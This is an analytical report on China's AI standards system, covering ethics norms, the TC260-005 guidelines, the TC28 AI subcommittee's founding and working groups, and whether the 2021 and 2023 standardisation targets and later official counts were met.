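Much of China's work on AI ethics has taken place outside the standards system. In September 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms issued by a national expert committee on AI governance. They contain six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and controllability, and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms included values missing from the ethics entry in the 2020 guidelines, but they were not a technical standard.

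The government later turned to regulation. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) reports that ten departments issued trial measures for AI ethics review on 2 April 2026. The earlier draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other developers to set up ethics review committees or use outside ones. According to CSET's summary of the draft, the committees would confirm that a technology did not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

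TC260-005 seems to be the closest match to the standards that HB called for. TC260 published this set of guidelines on ethics and safety in AI applications on 19 May 2026. It is a reference document, not a national standard, and SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) notes that it creates no new rules. TC260's explanation, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), sets out nine principles and three minimum requirements: maintain human control, prevent the misuse of data and pay attention to vulnerable groups. The first of its six categories of impact is the challenge to human control.

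Accounts of the document's priorities differ. TC260 lists human well-being first among its principles and respect for life second, and World Internet Conference (2026) also emphasises human-centred development. SESEC's analysts, however, concluded that the guidelines rank national interest and social order above individual well-being. The principles are too general to show which one should take priority when they conflict.

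TC260 has also begun to address medicine, the first of the 2020 ethics priorities. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft guide that keeps physicians as the decision-makers in medical practice. The draft is part of TC260's security work, but it bears directly on the question of medical responsibility that the committee raised in 2019. A second draft released with it covers education, which was not among the 2020 ethics priorities.

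## TC28's role and the targets for 2021 and 2023

The 2020 guidelines do not name TC28 or give it a task. TC28 was an obvious recipient of the notice to "relevant" committees because the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) had approved an AI subcommittee under it that spring. Zhao dates the subcommittee's creation to April 2020, while the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) gives March. The subcommittee held its founding meeting in Beijing on 6 August, two days after the guidelines came out.

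### The founding meeting

CESI organised the meeting with help from Tencent's YouTu laboratory and the speech technology company iFlytek. According to Huanqiu, the subcommittee started with 48 expert members and 173 organisational members. Its chair, Lin Ning, was a former Communist Party secretary of CESI.

The members began with a working group on basic standards and four research groups on models and algorithms, chips and systems, products and services, and trustworthiness. These subjects roughly match parts A, C, D and F of the guidelines and one entry in part H. No group covered industry applications, although the guidelines list 16 industries.

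Guo Huanxin, a deputy director in the market regulator's standards department, called the subcommittee a "national team" for AI standards and cited the guidelines as part of its groundwork. Guo asked the members to set up internal rules, improve the overall design of the standards system, turn new technology into standards faster and continue the international work. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told the meeting that the urgent problems were computing power and isolated stores of data. Gao wanted standards to give AI models a common form and unify the interfaces for developing and using them.

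The subcommittee pledged to step up the development and testing of key standards "in accordance with" the guidelines, which is the most direct link between the document and TC28's work. Wu (2020) lists more modest plans for the rest of 2020: recruitment procedures, a website, further work on knowledge graphs, proposals for standards on evaluation models, and a draft report on "new infrastructure", a government investment programme that included AI.

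### How the committees share the work

The AI subcommittee is responsible for national standards on AI foundations, technology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications. These areas cover most of the 2020 classification, but other bodies had already started work on large parts of it. Separate subcommittees within TC28 handle biometrics, user interfaces and computer graphics, and its working groups handle big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. Other committees, such as TC260, had their own AI projects.

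The General Group coordinates these bodies. According to SESEC, this includes the content of national standards and who works on them. In 2021, CESI recommended that the AI subcommittee coordinate AI with related information technologies and that the General Group do the same for the wider economy.

Besides preparing the standards system and running the subcommittee's secretariat, CESI leads the basic standards group, according to SESEC, with deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecommunications company ZTE. These overlapping roles give the work continuity, but they also mean that much of the evidence about progress comes from the institute responsible for achieving it.

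SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that if SAC considers a project mainly about using AI in one industry, the subcommittee can propose it only as an industry standard. This rule especially affects computer vision. It also means a count of national standards will miss much of the work on part G, the industry applications.

The subcommittee had 14 working groups by December 2023, including a new medical group under the National Health Commission, with hospitals as members. By July 2025 it had 27 groups, 62 expert members and 602 enterprise members, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). In December 2025 it was still a subcommittee of TC28 and planned further groups for industries such as petrochemicals, machinery and cars.

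The industry ministry has also planned its own AI standards committee. Its undated founding plan covers terminology, datasets, hardware, large models, operations, security and ethics, nearly the same topics as the subcommittee. The secretariat would be at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, not at CESI. The two committees could divide the work between industry and national standards, but the plan does not mention the AI subcommittee or explain how to avoid duplication.

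### Mirroring the international committee

The AI subcommittee is China's mirror committee for ISO/IEC SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI standards. A mirror committee manages a country's part in the international work by registering national experts, following drafts and votes, preparing proposals and helping to turn finished international standards into national ones. The basic standards group handles this work for China.

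SESEC reported in 2023 that SAC's rule is that China should in principle convert every ISO/IEC SC 42 standard that "should be converted". Under this wording, SAC decides which ones those are. The subcommittee planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, without changes so that it could support certification in China. By July 2025, the basic standards group had adopted two key international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the one on terminology.

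The number of registered experts is a poor measure of participation. In December 2023 the secretariat announced that it would remove 42 of China's 85 registered experts for inactivity. It then recruited replacements, and the total reached 106 by July 2025. Leadership posts are better evidence. By the end of 2025, Chinese experts convened the ISO/IEC SC 42 working groups on data and on computational approaches, and a Chinese expert was also secretary of the second.

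### What the targets required

Some of the targets are much easier to check than others.

| Deadline | Target | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Settle the overall design of AI standardisation, study the general rules for building the system and writing standards, and clarify how the standards relate | Only by judgement |
| 2021 | Complete pre-research on more than 20 key standards, in areas such as general technologies, field technologies and ethics | In principle, but the guidelines do not list the standards |
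| 2023 | Initially establish an AI standards system, with a focus on urgently needed standards for data, algorithms, systems and services | Only by judgement |
| 2023 | Advance standards first in manufacturing, transport, finance, security, homes, elder care, environmental protection, education, healthcare and justice | Partly, since no sector has a required number |
| 2023 | Build a platform for testing and verifying AI standards that can serve the public | Yes, though the guidelines do not define its scope |

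Pre-research (预研) is study done before anyone formally proposes a standard. A committee could therefore meet the only numerical target without starting to draft any standards.

### Results by 2021

The 215 AI standards that CESI listed in a July 2021 appendix are mainly ones China already had, rather than output from the guidelines. The appendix marks 162 entries as issued, 42 as under study, one as in review and 10 as still to be developed. Five entries appear twice, which leaves 210 different standards. Of the 162 issued entries, 147 date from 2019 or earlier, and many concern fingerprints, industrial robots or smart cities.

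The overall design was in place by then, at least on paper, since the classification existed and CESI had sorted standards into it.

The pre-research target is harder to judge. All 42 entries under study have project numbers, so they had probably passed the pre-research stage, and most of the numbers date from 2017 to 2019. Only eight different projects have numbers from 2020 or 2021. Adding the 10 standards still to be developed gives 18 fairly new projects, with five months of the year left. The committees may well have reached 20, but this can't be confirmed from the list, which would not include pre-research that had not yet led to a planned standard.

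Ethics, which the target names, had one entry, a planned group standard on AI risk assessment. CESI also included this standard among ten key standards to promote in the near future. The other nine were mostly about computing, machine learning systems and data labelling.

### Results by 2023

In December 2023, at the second deadline, the AI subcommittee reported five published national standards, 11 under development and nine awaiting formal approval as projects. It also had 12 industry standards under study and three awaiting approval. These figures are much smaller than CESI's 215 because they exclude older standards and those of other committees.

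Some of the published standards came from projects that the subcommittee had inherited in 2020. Its standards on a knowledge graph framework and on platform computing resources came out in 2022. But several standards on algorithms and systems missed the deadline. For example, the national standard for evaluating deep learning algorithms was still under development and came out in 2025.

This may count as an "initially established" system, depending on how much weight one gives "initially". There was a classification, a committee and a first set of standards, but the subcommittee was already helping the industry ministry prepare the 2024 edition. According to SESEC, large models had changed the industry so much that the old system no longer properly guided new standards.

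#### The ten sectors

Progress in the ten priority sectors was uneven from the start. CESI's 2021 list has 14 entries under transport, 11 under manufacturing, five under healthcare and one under homes. It has none under finance, education, environmental protection, courts or public security, and no category for elder care. Some relevant standards are listed under other categories, such as one on smart campuses under smart cities, so these counts overstate the gaps.

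The subcommittee started work on most industries late. As of December 2023, its six newest working groups included ones for medicine, smart living and electric power, though electric power was not among the ten sectors. It set up ten more groups for industrial applications in 2024, after the deadline. Other committees and ministries may have done more, particularly in transport, but the available counts do not show progress in all ten sectors by the end of 2023.

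#### The testing platform

CESI was still recommending a public technical service platform for AI standardisation in July 2021. A working test tool, AISBench, existed by December 2023. It measures the performance of AI servers on different combinations of chips, learning frameworks and operating systems, and supports a 2021 group standard on testing server performance. CESI led work on an international version of the standard, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2022, and a national version followed in 2025. Huawei, Inspur, Sugon and the American chipmaker NVIDIA took part in the drafting.

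AISBench meets part of the target. It gives manufacturers a common way to test one kind of product against a standard, but the guidelines called for a platform for AI standards in general. CESI later added testing for large models and developed aiconntest, an open-source platform for checking whether AI products work together. CESI has built this testing capacity piece by piece, much of it after 2023, and the subcommittee's plan for 2026 still included a test bed for its standards on matching software to hardware.

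### Counts since the second deadline

Officials have announced several totals since 2023, but these can't be added together or plotted on one growth curve because they cover different kinds of standards at different stages.

| Date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 83 national and 53 industry | Standards described as published | SESEC |
| December 2025 | 344 (136 national, 208 industry) | Standards identified or planned for the system | SESEC |
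| June 2026 | Over 40 | National standards issued since the start of 2025 | SAC |
| August 2026 | Nearly 200 | "Key standards" successfully developed | Industry ministry |
| November 2026 | 78 | International standards whose development China leads or has led | Market regulator |

SESEC's two reports from 2025 conflict. The July report describes 83 national standards as published, but according to the December report, the subcommittee and the General Group had "identified" 83 national and 197 industry standards as of July. The later description is more plausible because five of the working groups in the July report account for at most 19 published or adopted national standards between them. Other groups or committees would have had to supply more than 60 for all 83 to have been published.

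The figure of 344 is therefore best read as the size of a work programme. It grew by 64 in six months because the planners added projects, including nine guidance documents on AI agents.

SAC's own figure, the firmest evidence of recent output, is more than 40 national AI standards issued since the start of 2025, according to Yicai's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026). They include the server performance tests, a series on large models and standards for grading smart devices. At that rate, China was issuing more national AI standards every few months than the subcommittee had published in total by the end of 2023.

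The August figure is larger. Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) reports a statement by Xin Guobin, the vice-minister of industry, that China had successfully developed (成功研制) nearly 200 key AI standards. Xin did not separate national standards from industry ones or say how many were in force. The two announcements are compatible if the larger total includes industry standards and older work.

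China has probably met the 2024 edition's target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. The national standards issued since 2025 nearly reach that number on their own, without counting industry standards or any standards issued in the second half of 2024.

The 78 international AI standards led by China consist of 29 basic standards and 49 for particular industries, such as manufacturing, logistics and water supply, according to 王 (2026) in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*. The regulator did not say how many are finished. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published standards in ISO/IEC SC 42 and were leading five more. Most of the 78 must therefore belong to other international committees or have begun in 2026. Fifteen Chinese technical bodies are working on the industry standards alone.

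### Industrial policy and international participation

SESEC concluded in December 2025 that China treats AI standards as a core tool of industrial and technology policy, intended to build a "sovereign domestic ecosystem" and influence global technical norms. SESEC is not neutral, since the European Commission helps fund it and its tasks include promoting European and international standards in China. But it based its conclusion largely on statements by the subcommittee's own leaders.

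The evidence of commercial aims is strongest in computing. In 2023 the subcommittee prioritized matching software with hardware because China was promoting its own chips, servers and learning frameworks. Two years later, Yang Lei of CESI described a move from an "open-loop" AI industry, dependent on foreign chips, models and tests, to a "closed-loop" one that would supply all of them at home. Commercial aims are plain in other areas too. SAC expects its grading of smart devices to help carry out industrial support policies and expose products falsely sold as intelligent.

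NVIDIA's participation in the server tests shows that foreign companies could contribute even in a sensitive field, though Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two national standards on large models. In 2023, the subcommittee discussed merging AI standards with the programme for domestically produced information technology, but the participants did not reach an agreement.

International participation is compatible with SESEC's reading, since half of that reading concerns influence abroad, but it limits what China can achieve alone. Experts from other countries take part in ISO/IEC SC 42 and their national bodies vote on its drafts, so a Chinese project leader cannot simply turn a domestic text into an international standard. The six published documents that China led cover generally useful subjects, including data quality, the controllability of automated AI systems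 and ways to measure how well a model classifies things. China's adoption of the management standard also gives companies common requirements at home and abroad.

The Chinese government points to data quality as a success. People's Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) reports that the European Union has adopted a China-led data quality standard as an important basis for assessing whether AI systems comply with EU rules. The standard is probably ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024), which sets out a process for managing data quality. The article does not identify the EU decision, so it is unclear whether the standard has a formal role in European law or serves only as a reference.
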